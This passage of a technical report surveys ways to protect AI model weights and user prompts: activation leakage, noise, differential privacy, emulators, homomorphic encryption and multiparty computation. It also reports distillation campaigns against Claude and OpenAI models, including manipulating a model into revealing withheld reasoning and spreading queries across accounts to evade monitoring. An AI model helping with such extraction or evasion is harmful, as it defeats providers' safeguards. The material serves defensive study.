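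Activations expose more than answers do. Someone who sees only answers sees the combined effect of dozens of layers, and the nonlinear functions between those layers kept Carlini and colleagues from going past the last one. Activations show the values entering and leaving a single layer, which is much simpler to study than a whole model. They also contain nearly everything about the input. In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (Politis and Pappas, 2026), a client runs the first six layers of GPT-2, a small open model, and a server runs the other six. From the activations that pass between them, an observer who had the public weights of the client's layers recovered 94.20% of the client's tokens. The experiment put the user's text at risk, not the weights, and an observer of a secret model would not start with half of its layers, but the result shows that activations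 keep detailed information about the input.

Gradients depend on the weights most directly. In the toy layer, one gradient was equal to a weight. According to Carlini and colleagues, Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker who can obtain gradients from a two-layer ReLU network can copy it almost bit for bit. In the GPT-2 experiment, adding gradients raised the share of recovered tokens only from 94.20% to 97.38%, but it raised the share of 32-token passages recovered without a mistake from 13.71% to 37.77%.

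Access to internals also puts training data at greater risk. In *LeakBoost*, Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) used the activations of image classifiers to test whether pictures had been in the training set. They measured how often a method ranks a training picture above an unseen one, on which random guessing would score 0.5. Using activations raised the scores of existing methods from between 0.53 and 0.62 to between 0.81 and 0.88. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that an auditor could use activations to detect lies, but a developer has several reasons to hesitate before returning them, even to an auditor.

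### Noise and rounding

The obvious remedy is for the API to add independent random noise to each logit before returning it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation (its typical size) of 1. In the two-token version of the toy model, "yes" has a logit of 5 and "no" has 6. The noise would put "yes" ahead about 24% of the time, so users would sometimes get wrong answers when the decision was close.

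The noise would not protect the logits for long either. If a user sends the same prompt $n$ times and averages the replies, the noise shrinks to

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is its original size. Ten thousand repeats cut it a hundredfold, so the average would be within a few hundredths of the true logit. The honest user who asks once gets the full noise, and the patient attacker gets almost none of it.

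A provider can avoid this by fixing the noise for each prompt, so that repeating a prompt returns the same noisy numbers. Carlini and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and on the logits they had recovered from ada and babbage. More noise made the extracted layer less accurate, but they expect it to make the outputs less useful too, and they present the experiments as preliminary.

Rounding gave even less protection in their tests. Companies often round weights to save memory, which slightly changes every output. When the team rounded the weights of LLaMA-7B from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, they found the same hidden dimension with the same number of queries. Returning only the chosen word instead of a list of 100,000 scores is a much more drastic kind of rounding, but it still failed to hide the logits as long as users could influence the choice with logit bias.

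Results for activations and gradients are similar. Politis and Pappas found that the observer kept most of what it gained from the gradients even after they were rounded or had noise added. They also tested a defence called secret mixup, which blends each set of activations with a decoy made from earlier training data. It reduced the share of passages recovered perfectly to at most 1.48%, but the observer still recovered between 83% and 91% of the tokens, enough to understand most of what the client wrote. *SpliTEE* cites earlier work by Dong and colleagues, who added noise to a language model's internal activations and could reduce reconstruction only by making the output substantially worse. Some designs shuffle activations instead of adding noise to them.

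### What differential privacy protects

All these experiments measure how much a certain amount of noise hinders a certain attack. Differential privacy gives a guarantee against every attack, for a carefully limited secret. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and for any set of results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

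A small $\varepsilon$ means that adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the odds of any result. The extra term $\delta$ allows for a tiny probability of failure.

Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have a rare disease. One person can change the count by at most 1, and this maximum change is called the sensitivity of the calculation. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak) of scale $1/\varepsilon$ meets the definition with $\delta=0$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the noise has a typical size of about 14, and changing the true count from 41 to 42 changes the chance of any published figure by at most 10.5%, since $e^{0.1}\approx 1.105$. If the hospital answers the same question again with fresh noise, the two values of $\varepsilon$ add up. After 10,000 answers the total is 1,000, and the guarantee is meaningless. The average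 of those answers would be accurate to about 0.14, which is enough to tell 41 from 42.

In machine learning, the record is usually a training example. Developers add noise while they train the model, so the finished weights depend very little on any single document or picture. This directly counters tests like the one in *LeakBoost*, but it reduces accuracy. De, Berrada and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2022 that a privately fine-tuned image classifier reached 86.7% on ImageNet, a standard test, 4.3 percentage points below the best result without privacy. They used $\varepsilon=8$, a loose guarantee because $e^{8}$ is nearly 3,000. In 2025 Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, to a stricter standard, and judged it comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

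Google then published VaultGemma's weights for anyone to download. This was consistent with the guarantee, because differential privacy of this kind protects the people in the training data, not the owner of the weights. If a developer applied the same formula to the weights, with $D$ and $D'$ standing for two different models, a small $\varepsilon$ would require any two models, good or bad, to give each answer with almost the same probability, and nobody would have a reason to use either. The formula could instead protect each single weight, since changing one weight in billions barely affects the answers, but an imitator doesn't need to learn any single weight.

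*SpliTEE* applies differential privacy to the user's prompt. The provider's trusted hardware is slow, so it passes the large matrix multiplications to an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), which the provider could observe. Before sending the activations, the trusted side adds noise to them. It later subtracts the effect of that noise from the result. In the toy layer, suppose the activations are $(3,1)$ and the noise is $(0.4,-0.3)$:

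$$W\begin{pmatrix}3.4\\0.7\end{pmatrix}-W\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\-0.3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6.1\\5.5\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1.1\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\6\end{pmatrix}$$

The GPU receives only 3.4 and 0.7, and the answer is still right. The noise reduces accuracy very little here because it is subtracted before the answer reaches the user, whereas noise on an API's outputs has to stay in them to protect anything. The noise can't be too large, because computers round very large numbers more coarsely and the subtraction then leaves errors behind.

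An attacker's model could reconstruct prompts from the activations with almost 80% accuracy without the noise, but did not do significantly better than guessing common words once the noise was added. In tests on two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, the split system ran nearly twice as fast as one kept entirely inside the trusted hardware, and up to 43% faster than an adaptation of an older design called Slalom. The guarantee assumes the GPU is honest-but-curious. The GPU also has to hold the matrix $W$ in readable form to multiply by it, so a customer who owned the machine would have the weights.

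### Emulators

A developer can also make a less accurate copy of the model and give that away. Xiao, Lin and Han proposed this in *Offsite-Tuning* (2023) for a customer who wants to fine-tune a secret model on secret data. The developer sends the customer an adapter, which consists of a few of the model's own layers, and an emulator, a smaller and less accurate stand-in for the rest. The customer trains the adapter with the emulator attached and sends it back, and the developer plugs it into the full model. Neither the data nor the full model changes hands. Xiao, Lin and Han reported accuracy comparable to ordinary fine-tuning, with training 6.5 times as fast.

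For this to work, the emulator has to resemble the original closely enough that changes to the adapter carry over, but perform badly enough that the customer would still prefer the original. Xiao, Lin and Han checked the second condition by comparing the customer's tuned emulator with the full model after the tuned adapter was put back in. They measured the gap on certain tasks, and it doesn't limit what a determined customer could do by training the emulator further. The simplest way to make an emulator is to leave out some of the layers, which leaves exact copies of the rest. ScaleOT, a successor that Yao and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the less important layers with small substitute networks and compresses the others. They report almost no loss compared with full fine-tuning and better protection of the model, but this too rests on experiments. For a frontier model, even a clearly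 inferior emulator might be worth stealing.

### Distillation on an industrial scale

Competitors who receive no emulator can make their own by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to produce cheaper versions. Distillation needs only the text that every customer receives, so no change to logits or log-probabilities prevents it.

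In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had attributed a single campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a later Anthropic report. Also in September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory that names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. In the agencies' view, distillation made the companies' development significantly faster and cheaper.

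These accusations come from the companies' competitors and from a rival government, and the attribution can be weak. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, describes an operation against its own models. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it linked parts of the operation to people associated with Moonshot. Counts of exchanges measure how much text the imitators collected, and are only weak evidence of how much that text improved their models.

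The most valuable text seems to be the model's reasoning, the long working-out it produces before an answer, which providers now usually hide or summarise. The operators in the September case manipulated the model's interactions until it reproduced reasoning that the interface was supposed to withhold. They did this without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a later OpenAI test in which student models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security tasks than those trained on summaries.

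Both companies report that new defences work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports, on early evidence, that harvested data fell by around 90 to 99%. OpenAI measured how often testers could extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts. The rate was 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. The second figure comes from an internal benchmark, so it covers the methods OpenAI's own testers tried. O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it so they can notice when an autonomous system is going wrong.

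### Query limits and monitoring

Providers also limit how many questions a customer may ask and watch for suspicious patterns. These measures make imitation harder, but no one has proved how many answers are safe to give. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting logit-bias queries for each prompt but found several problems. The threshold could not depend on the model's hidden dimension, or it would reveal that dimension. The provider would also have to pool all its users' records to catch one attacker with many accounts, which would reduce everyone's privacy.

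Monitoring is difficult because an imitator's questions can look just like a customer's. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) therefore analyzes traffic across a series of requests, because a signal too weak to see in one query may build up over many. Imitators can respond by spreading their requests across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in February averaged fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe companies that divide their requests among several providers and middlemen, switch routes when one is blocked, and test the replies for signs of countermeasures.

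All of this assumes the developer can see the traffic. If a sealed model runs in a customer's own data centre, the developer can enforce a query limit only if the machine counts the queries, and can look for suspicious patterns only if the customer agrees to share the logs.

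## Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption (HE) could in principle let a developer run a model on untrusted hardware without revealing its weights. The host would compute on encrypted numbers, and only someone with the secret key could read the result. In 2009, Craig Gentry published the first scheme that could run any computation this way. However, most systems built for language models encrypt only the user's prompt.

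### Computing on numbers the server cannot read

Researchers who run language models under encryption mostly use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic that Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song introduced in 2017. A toy version shows how it works. Its secret key is a single number, $s=7$, and all arithmetic is modulo 1,000,000, so only the last six digits count.

A client wants to run the toy layer from earlier on the inputs 3 and 1. To encrypt the 3, the client multiplies it by a scale of 100, which makes room for a small error, and adds a random error of +2 to get 302. It then draws a random number $a=412{,}358$ and computes

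$$b=a\cdot s+302=2{,}886{,}808\equiv 886{,}808 \pmod{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The ciphertext is the pair (886,808, 412,358). Anyone with the key can subtract $7\times 412{,}358$ from the first number to get 302, then divide by the scale to get 3.02. The pair is a Learning with Errors sample with a message added, so with realistic numbers it looks random to anyone without the key. The client encrypts the 1 in the same way, with an error of −1, and gets (116,504, 730,915).

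The server knows the weights. The first row of $W$ is 2 and −1, so it doubles the first pair and subtracts the second:

$$(2\cdot 886{,}808-116{,}504,\;\; 2\cdot 412{,}358-730{,}915)\equiv(657{,}112,\;93{,}801)$$

The client decrypts this as $657{,}112-7\times 93{,}801=505$, or 5.05. The second row gives 599, or 5.99. The correct answers are 5 and 6, and the server computed both without seeing any of the client's numbers. The errors have grown, from 2 to 5 in the first answer. CKKS treats them like the rounding errors of ordinary computer arithmetic, so every answer is approximate.

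Multiplying two ciphertexts together is harder. A language model needs this in its attention step, which multiplies activations by other activations. The product of the two hidden values is

$$(b_1-a_1s)(b_2-a_2s)=b_1b_2-(a_1b_2+a_2b_1)\,s+a_1a_2\,s^2$$

The $s^2$ term gives the result three parts instead of two. The server turns it back into a pair using an evaluation key, which the client prepares in advance and which contains encrypted information about the secret key. This operation, called key switching, is one of the main computational burdens of HE.

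The scale also grows. The hidden values 302 and 99 multiply to 29,898, which stands for 2.9898 at a scale of 10,000. The server therefore rescales by dividing the ciphertext by 100, which brings the hidden value to about 299 at the old scale of 100. Rescaling keeps the error under control, but it shrinks the modulus from 1,000,000 to 10,000. A few more multiplications would leave no room for the message. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on several types of graphics processor in which the starting modulus was a product of 47 primes and each rescaling removed one or more of them.

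When the modulus is nearly used up, the server has to refresh the ciphertext, a step called bootstrapping. Gentry's idea was to have the server run the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key. In CKKS, the server first raises the modulus to its full size. This leaves the right value plus an unknown multiple of the old modulus, and the server removes that multiple with a polynomial that approximates taking a remainder. The result is a fresh ciphertext of nearly the same number. In tests by You and colleagues, one refresh took 18.8 milliseconds on one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre processor. A language model needs a great many refreshes.

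Real ciphertexts hold thousands of numbers each, in positions called slots. The settings in those tests give 32,768 slots, and one addition or multiplication acts on all of them at once. A matrix multiplication also has to add numbers in different slots, so the server must rotate the list to line them up, and every rotation needs another key switch. When Llama-3-8B writes its answer one token at a time, each token has only 4,096 activations, which would leave seven eighths of the slots empty. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) fills the empty slots with interleaved copies of the same list, and needs between 7.2 and 2,521 times fewer rotations than earlier methods.

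### Polynomials in place of softmax

CKKS can add and multiply but can't directly compute an exponential, a division or a square root. Softmax uses exponentials and division, and other parts of a language model use square roots, so a designer has to replace each of these functions with a polynomial, which uses only additions and multiplications.

A polynomial approximates such a function well only over a limited range. For example, $1+x+x^2/2$ is close to $e^x$ near zero. At $x=0.5$ it gives 1.625, and the true value is 1.649, but at $x=5$ it gives 18.5, and the true value is 148.4. Polynomials of higher degree work over wider ranges but need more multiplications, and therefore more refreshing. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, which describes a system called Themis, gives an upper bound on the degree needed, which grows in proportion to the width of the range for functions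 of limited smoothness.

A server can simplify softmax by computing it for halved logits and then correcting the result. The toy model's logits were 5 and 6. Halved, they are 2.5 and 3, and softmax gives about 0.378 and 0.622. Squaring these gives 0.143 and 0.387, and dividing each by their sum gives 27% and 73%, the same probabilities as before. If the server halves the logits several times, it can start in a narrow range where a short polynomial is accurate, then undo each halving with the same correction. Themis uses a version of this method.

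Language models also have a few activations far larger than the rest, which would force the designer to cover a very wide range. Themis uses two remedies from earlier work. It puts a fixed public prefix before the prompt, because the largest values tend to occur at special tokens near the start. It also rotates the activations, which spreads a large value over many positions. For example, rotating (10, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (7.1, 7.1). The designers choose the ranges by running the model on sample text, but a new prompt can still produce a value outside them, so they add safety margins and checks for out-of-range values.

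### Whose secrets the encryption keeps

Themis does not protect the weights, and its division of work would expose some of them to the client. The client looks up the list of numbers that represents each token before encrypting anything, so it needs the model's embedding table. In Llama-3-8B, that table has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 525 million weights, more than 6% of the model. Meta has already published those weights, but the developer of a secret model would have to give clients its table or find another way to do the lookup.

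Yu and colleagues have the more ambitious goal of hiding a proprietary model's weights from the client as well as the prompt from the server, which holds the model unencrypted. They base the protocol's security on that of CKKS. The standard CKKS guarantee protects data only against people who don't have the key, and here the client has it. The guarantee therefore supports the privacy of the prompt, but hiding the weights from the client needs an additional argument.

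If the developer runs the server, the weights are about as safe as behind an ordinary API, but encryption prevents the developer from searching prompts for signs of distillation or misuse. The developer can still count the prompts. Depending on the design, the client may also receive more than an API would return. Choosing the most likely token under encryption takes a lot of computation, and a server that skips this step has to return all the logits, which Carlini and colleagues needed to recover the last layer of OpenAI's models. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* presents ways to choose the token on the server with less computation.

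### When the host holds encrypted weights

To protect weights from an untrusted host, the developer would have to encrypt the weights and keep the key. This is mathematically possible but would require more computation. In Themis, the large matrix multiplications combine unencrypted weights with encrypted activations, and only the attention step multiplies ciphertexts together. With encrypted weights, nearly every multiplication in the model would involve two ciphertexts and need key switching.

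Encrypting the weights would also make them take up far more space. With the settings used for TurboFHE, a fresh ciphertext occupies about 25 megabytes, or 750 bytes for each number in it. An ordinary copy of Llama-3-8B uses two bytes per weight, or about 16 gigabytes in total. Encrypted with these settings, the weights would fill about 6 terabytes. Using a smaller modulus for the weights would save some of this space but allow fewer multiplications before a refresh.

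At the end, the host has an encrypted answer but can't have the key, because the key would also decrypt the weights. The developer must therefore stay online to decrypt every answer, and it can read the customer's answers. This gives the developer back some control, since it can count the answers and refuse to decrypt more. But homomorphic encryption doesn't check that the ciphertext a host submits is really an answer. A dishonest host could submit something else, such as part of the encrypted model, and the developer would need another method to detect this. Splitting the key among several parties, so that no single one can decrypt, is a form of multiparty computation.

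### What the errors give away

Even when everyone follows the rules, a decrypted result can reveal more than the answer. In the toy example, the client decrypted the first output as 505. It had chosen the errors +2 and −1 itself, so it learns two things about the two weights in that row:

$$3w_1+w_2=5,\qquad 2w_1-w_2=5$$

The left equation is the answer, which the client is entitled to know, and infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy it. The right equation comes from the leftover error. Only the weights 2 and −1 satisfy both equations, so the client learns the whole row of weights from one answer.

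A scheme has circuit privacy if the person who decrypts learns nothing about the computation beyond its result. The basic guarantee of homomorphic encryption does not include it. In a real model, dozens of layers, rescalings and refreshes mix the errors so thoroughly that nobody could read off the weights this way, but that difficulty does not prove circuit privacy. The usual remedy is for the server to add a fresh random error, much larger than the accumulated one, before it returns the ciphertext. This makes the answer less precise unless the designer chooses a larger modulus, which slows everything down.

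Another leak threatens the key. Li and Micciancio described it in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (2021). A decrypted CKKS result still contains its error, so somebody who holds a ciphertext and also sees the exact decrypted value knows an equation such as

$$886{,}808-412{,}358\,s\equiv 302$$

The equation no longer contains an unknown error, and the errors are what make Learning with Errors hard. The attacker in Li and Micciancio's paper is passive and only needs to see the decrypted results of honest computations. They tested four widely used libraries, HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE, and recovered the complete secret key with high probability and in modest running times.

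They did not break CKKS under its original definition of security, which assumes that the attacker never sees anything decrypted. In practice, clients sometimes share decrypted results, and the definition did not cover this. Several of the failures that Koblitz and Menezes collected also involved definitions that left out something that happens in practice. A client who keeps every result private is still safe, but one who shares results has to add noise to them first. In 2022 Li, Micciancio, Schultz and Sorrell used a variant of differential privacy to prove how much noise is enough.

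This matters most if the host holds encrypted weights. The host then has both the ciphertext and the decryption of every answer, which is the situation Li and Micciancio studied. The key at risk decrypts the whole model, so the developer could not safely return raw numbers. Returning only the chosen word, which is what most customers need, would reveal far less.

### Minutes instead of milliseconds

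Recent systems have made encrypted inference much faster, but it is still extremely slow. The figures below are for Llama-3-8B, with the prompt encrypted and the weights readable. Themis's designers built the THOR-style baseline by adapting an earlier system to this model.

| System | Task | Hardware | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR-style baseline | Process a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 1,651.9 |
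| Themis | Process a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366.4 |
| TurboFHE | Process a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 94.5 |
| TurboFHE | Process a 128-token prompt | Eight H100s | 25.3 |
| TurboFHE | Process a 128-token prompt | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 |
| Cachemir | Generate one token of the answer | GPU | Under 100 |

Themis was 4.5 times as fast as its baseline. TurboFHE was nearly four times as fast as Themis on the same type of processor, but it used different settings and a different method of encrypted inference. TurboFHE reimplemented that method from a published description because the original code was not public. It ran only 3.7 times as fast on eight H100s as on one.

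An H100 can read its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, according to the specifications that You and colleagues list. Without encryption, generating one token requires reading all 16 gigabytes of weights once, which takes about 5 milliseconds. If Cachemir takes close to 100 seconds, it is about 20,000 times slower. An H100 could process an unencrypted 128-token prompt in perhaps 10 milliseconds, so TurboFHE on one processor is about 10,000 times slower. The real gap is wider because ordinary servers handle many users' requests together and read the weights once for all of them.

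At 100 seconds per token, an answer of 200 English words would take more than seven hours. Frontier models are also far larger than Llama-3-8B. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 400 billion weights would need about 80 minutes per token on the same hardware. Many large models save computation by sending each token through only a few of their parts. Encryption would hide from the server which parts to use, so the server would have to compute them all or do extra computation to select them under encryption.

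The software is still improving quickly. THOR took a reported 602 seconds to run BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, on an A100, an older NVIDIA processor. TurboFHE needed 24.6 seconds on the same type of processor. A few more gains of that size would make encrypted prompts practical for small models and users who don't need quick results, such as a hospital that can wait overnight. Encrypting the weights too would be slower than any system in the table, since all of them keep the weights readable.

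### The Ring-LWE assumption

CKKS would be even slower if it used plain Learning with Errors, in which every sample has its own list of random numbers. It uses Ring-LWE, where the lists are the coefficients of polynomials and the rule $X^n=-1$ keeps the polynomials from growing longer. With $n=2$, modulus 17 and the earlier secret $s=(4,7)$, multiplying gives

$$(5+3X)(4+7X)=20+47X+21X^2=-1+47X\equiv 16+13X \pmod{17}$$

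Adding a small error to each coefficient produces one Ring-LWE sample. The sample contains two equations about the secret, and the numbers in both come from the same pair, 5 and 3. At $n=65{,}536$, one list of 65,536 random numbers replaces a table of 4.3 billion. This reduction makes CKKS usable, but the equations are no longer independent, and an attacker may be able to exploit the pattern. Bootstrapping also relies on circular security, the assumption that it is safe to publish an encryption of the key under that same key.

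In 2012 Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev published a reduction showing that anyone who could break Ring-LWE could also solve hard problems about ideal lattices, which are grids of points with the same kind of algebraic structure as Ring-LWE. According to a June 2026 post on the cr.yp.to blog, attacks on ideal lattices have advanced so far that "no expert today would advocate relying on" them as a foundation. If the ideal-lattice problems are easy, the reduction guarantees nothing, although Ring-LWE might still be hard.

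### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, that attacks some versions of Ring-LWE and of its generalisation, Module-LWE. Module-LWE combines several polynomials of size $n$, and the number of polynomials is called the rank. For a fixed rank, the algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, about $n^{\log n}$ with unknown constants in the exponent. Raising $n$ from 256 to 65,536 quadruples the exponent of this running time, written as a power of 2, whereas it would multiply the exponent by 256 if the attack took exponential time. Increasing $n$ therefore adds much less protection than cryptographers had thought.

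Just before the papers came out, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, though he thought the attack impractical. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update that Aaronson added after seeing the paper. The running time is also exponential in a power of the rank, so the effect on real encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that dependence.

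Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that Anthropic had shared drafts on 16 November with the American government and independent cryptographers. Some of these cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 specialists. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concentrates on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards meant to resist quantum computers. The new attack needs vastly more computation against these standards than older attacks that are already infeasible. The panel estimated that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions. It expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether the improvements will reach practical systems.

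The other papers in the release strengthen the case for plain Learning with Errors, and Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems that runs on ordinary computers. CIRG mentions separate work that gives slightly faster attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers, based on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis is a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, announced on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards.

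These assurances do not extend to homomorphic encryption. CIRG doesn't mention it or give an estimate for CKKS, and NIST vouches for its own standards, which do not include CKKS. This gap could matter because the speedup grows with $n$. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep $n$ at 256 and gain security by adding polynomials. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) gives 1,024 as the largest size in any of the American lattice standards and explains that the attack needs far larger ones. CKKS belongs to the same mathematical family, has a rank of one, and typically uses an $n$ of 32,768 or 65,536 for language models.

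That does not mean the attack works on CKKS. Ryan points out that the modulus and the size of the errors also have an outsized effect, and CKKS differs from the standards here too. The modulus in ML-KEM is 3,329, while TurboFHE's settings allow one of up to 1,747 bits, counting the extra primes for key switching. A larger modulus generally makes Learning with Errors easier to break if the errors stay the same size, and designers compensate by making $n$ larger. An attack would weaken that compensation if the computation it needs rises slowly with $n$. To say by how much, someone would have to calculate the computation needed for CKKS's own settings.

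An attacker would still need a large quantum computer, which nobody has. But a host that receives encrypted weights can store them until someone builds one or finds a better attack, so the encryption would have to stay secure for as long as the weights are worth stealing. CIRG recommends designing systems so that operators can replace a broken scheme quickly, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. Replacing the scheme would not protect ciphertexts the host already has. Combining schemes is difficult because the server has to compute on the ciphertext and the practical homomorphic schemes all rely on lattices. Moving to plain Learning with Errors would avoid the algebraic pattern but lose the efficiency that makes CKKS usable.

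## Secure multiparty computation and zero-knowledge proofs

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) splits the work among two or more machines, whereas homomorphic encryption leaves it to one. Each machine has much less to compute, but sending messages between them can take longer than the arithmetic.

### Splitting numbers into shares

Most MPC systems for language models start with additive secret sharing. To share the input 3 from the toy layer, again working modulo 10, the client picks a random digit, say 8, as one share. The other share is $3-8=-5$, which is 5 modulo 10. Party A gets the 8 and party B gets the 5. The shares add up to 13, which is 3 modulo 10, but each share alone is a uniformly random digit and reveals nothing about the 3. Real systems use a far larger modulus, often $2^{64}$.

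Adding shared numbers takes no communication. Suppose A and B also hold 6 and 8, which are shares of 4. A adds its two shares, gets 14, and keeps the last digit, 4. B gets 13 and keeps 3. The new shares add up to 7, the right answer. Multiplying by a number that both parties know also takes no communication, since each party multiplies its own share.

Multiplying two secret numbers is harder. Suppose A holds 9 and B holds 3 as shares of the weight 2. The product $(8+5)(9+3)$ contains terms such as $8\times 3$, which combine one of A's numbers with one of B's. The usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses three more numbers, prepared in advance and split into shares: two random numbers $a$ and $b$, and their product $c$. Here $a=6$, $b=7$ and $c=42$, which is 2 modulo 10.

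| | Value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input $x$ | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Weight $w$ | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| $a$ | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| $b$ | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| $c=ab$ | 2 | 9 | 3 |

The parties subtract their shares of $a$ from their shares of $x$, announce the results and add them up. This gives $d=x-a=7$. In the same way they find $e=w-b=5$. Both numbers can be public because $a$ and $b$ are random masks. The product is then

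$$xw=(a+d)(b+e)=c+d\,b+e\,a+d\,e$$

A computes $9+7\cdot 1+5\cdot 2+7\cdot 5=61$, which is 1 modulo 10. B omits the $7\cdot 5$ term because A has already counted it, and computes $3+7\cdot 6+5\cdot 4=65$, which is 5 modulo 10. Their results add up to 6, which is $3\times 2$.

Each set of $a$, $b$ and $c$ can be used for only one multiplication. A trusted dealer can hand out the sets, or the parties can produce them with further cryptography. Many papers report the time this preparation takes separately from the "online" time, or leave it out.

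### Why nonlinear steps are slow

A round is one exchange of messages. Millions of multiplications can share a round if none depends on another's result, so a whole matrix multiplication takes very few rounds. Nonlinear functions take more because they require many small steps in sequence.

ReLU, for example, depends on whether a number is negative. Modulo 10, the digits 5 to 9 can stand for −5 to −1. The shares 8 and 5 add up to 3, which is positive, but 8 and 9 add up to 7, which stands for −3. Party A holds an 8 in both cases, so it can't tell which sign the number has. To find the sign without revealing the number, the parties have to compute the carries from adding their shares, and in a basic protocol each carry depends on the one before.

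Softmax is worse because it needs a maximum, exponentials and a division. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes each exponential by squaring a number six times, and each squaring has to wait for the previous one. If a round trip takes 80 milliseconds, a thousand successive rounds take 80 seconds, however fast the processors are. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which nonlinear layers took 75 to 90% of the total time.

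Function secret sharing reduces the number of rounds of communication. A dealer splits a function, such as "is this number below 100?", into two keys that look random. The parties reveal a masked version of the input, and each applies its own key to the masked input without further messages. The results are shares of the answer. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses this method for all nonlinear functions that act on one number at a time. The keys are large, and the parties can use them only once.

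Hybrid systems compute the linear layers under homomorphic encryption and the nonlinear ones with MPC. In *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the server computes a linear layer on values encrypted with CKKS, the scheme described in the previous section. Suppose the encrypted result is 5. The server adds a random 8 under encryption and sends the ciphertext to the client, which decrypts it and gets 13, or 3 modulo 10. The server keeps −8, or 2 modulo 10, as its own share. The 3 and the 2 are shares of 5, which neither side has seen. After the nonlinear step, the two sides turn their shares back into a fresh ciphertext, so the system never needs bootstrapping, the slow refresh that encryption-only systems rely on.

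### What the proofs guarantee

Zhu and colleagues prove that their protocol reveals nothing beyond the client's answer if both parties are semi-honest and the building blocks are secure. The proof describes a simulator, a program that receives one party's input and the client's answer but none of the other party's secrets. The simulator produces a fake record of all the messages the first party would see, and no efficient test can tell it from a real one. Since the first party could have made an equally good record itself, a real record can't help it work out the other party's secrets. The proof replaces the real messages with simulated ones, one component at a time, so every component has to be secure.

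The guarantee does not cover the answer. *SecDTD* (2026), another design for secure inference, explicitly leaves the answer unprotected because somebody has to be able to read it. The model's architecture and the length of the prompt also usually remain visible, according to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026).

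In EncFormer and SecMoE, the server belongs to the model's owner and holds the weights in readable form, so the protocols add only prompt privacy to an ordinary API. To protect the weights from a host, the developer must instead split them into shares and distribute these among two or three hosts. No single host then has the model, but the hosts must not collude. If a foreign government owns one data centre, at least one of the other hosts must therefore be outside its control.

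FuseFSS uses two servers that must not collude, but by default it treats the weights as public and protects only the prompts. Ma and colleagues say their method for nonlinear functions also works with secret-shared weights. The overhead they report does not measure the overhead of hiding a model from its hosts.

### A party that breaks the rules

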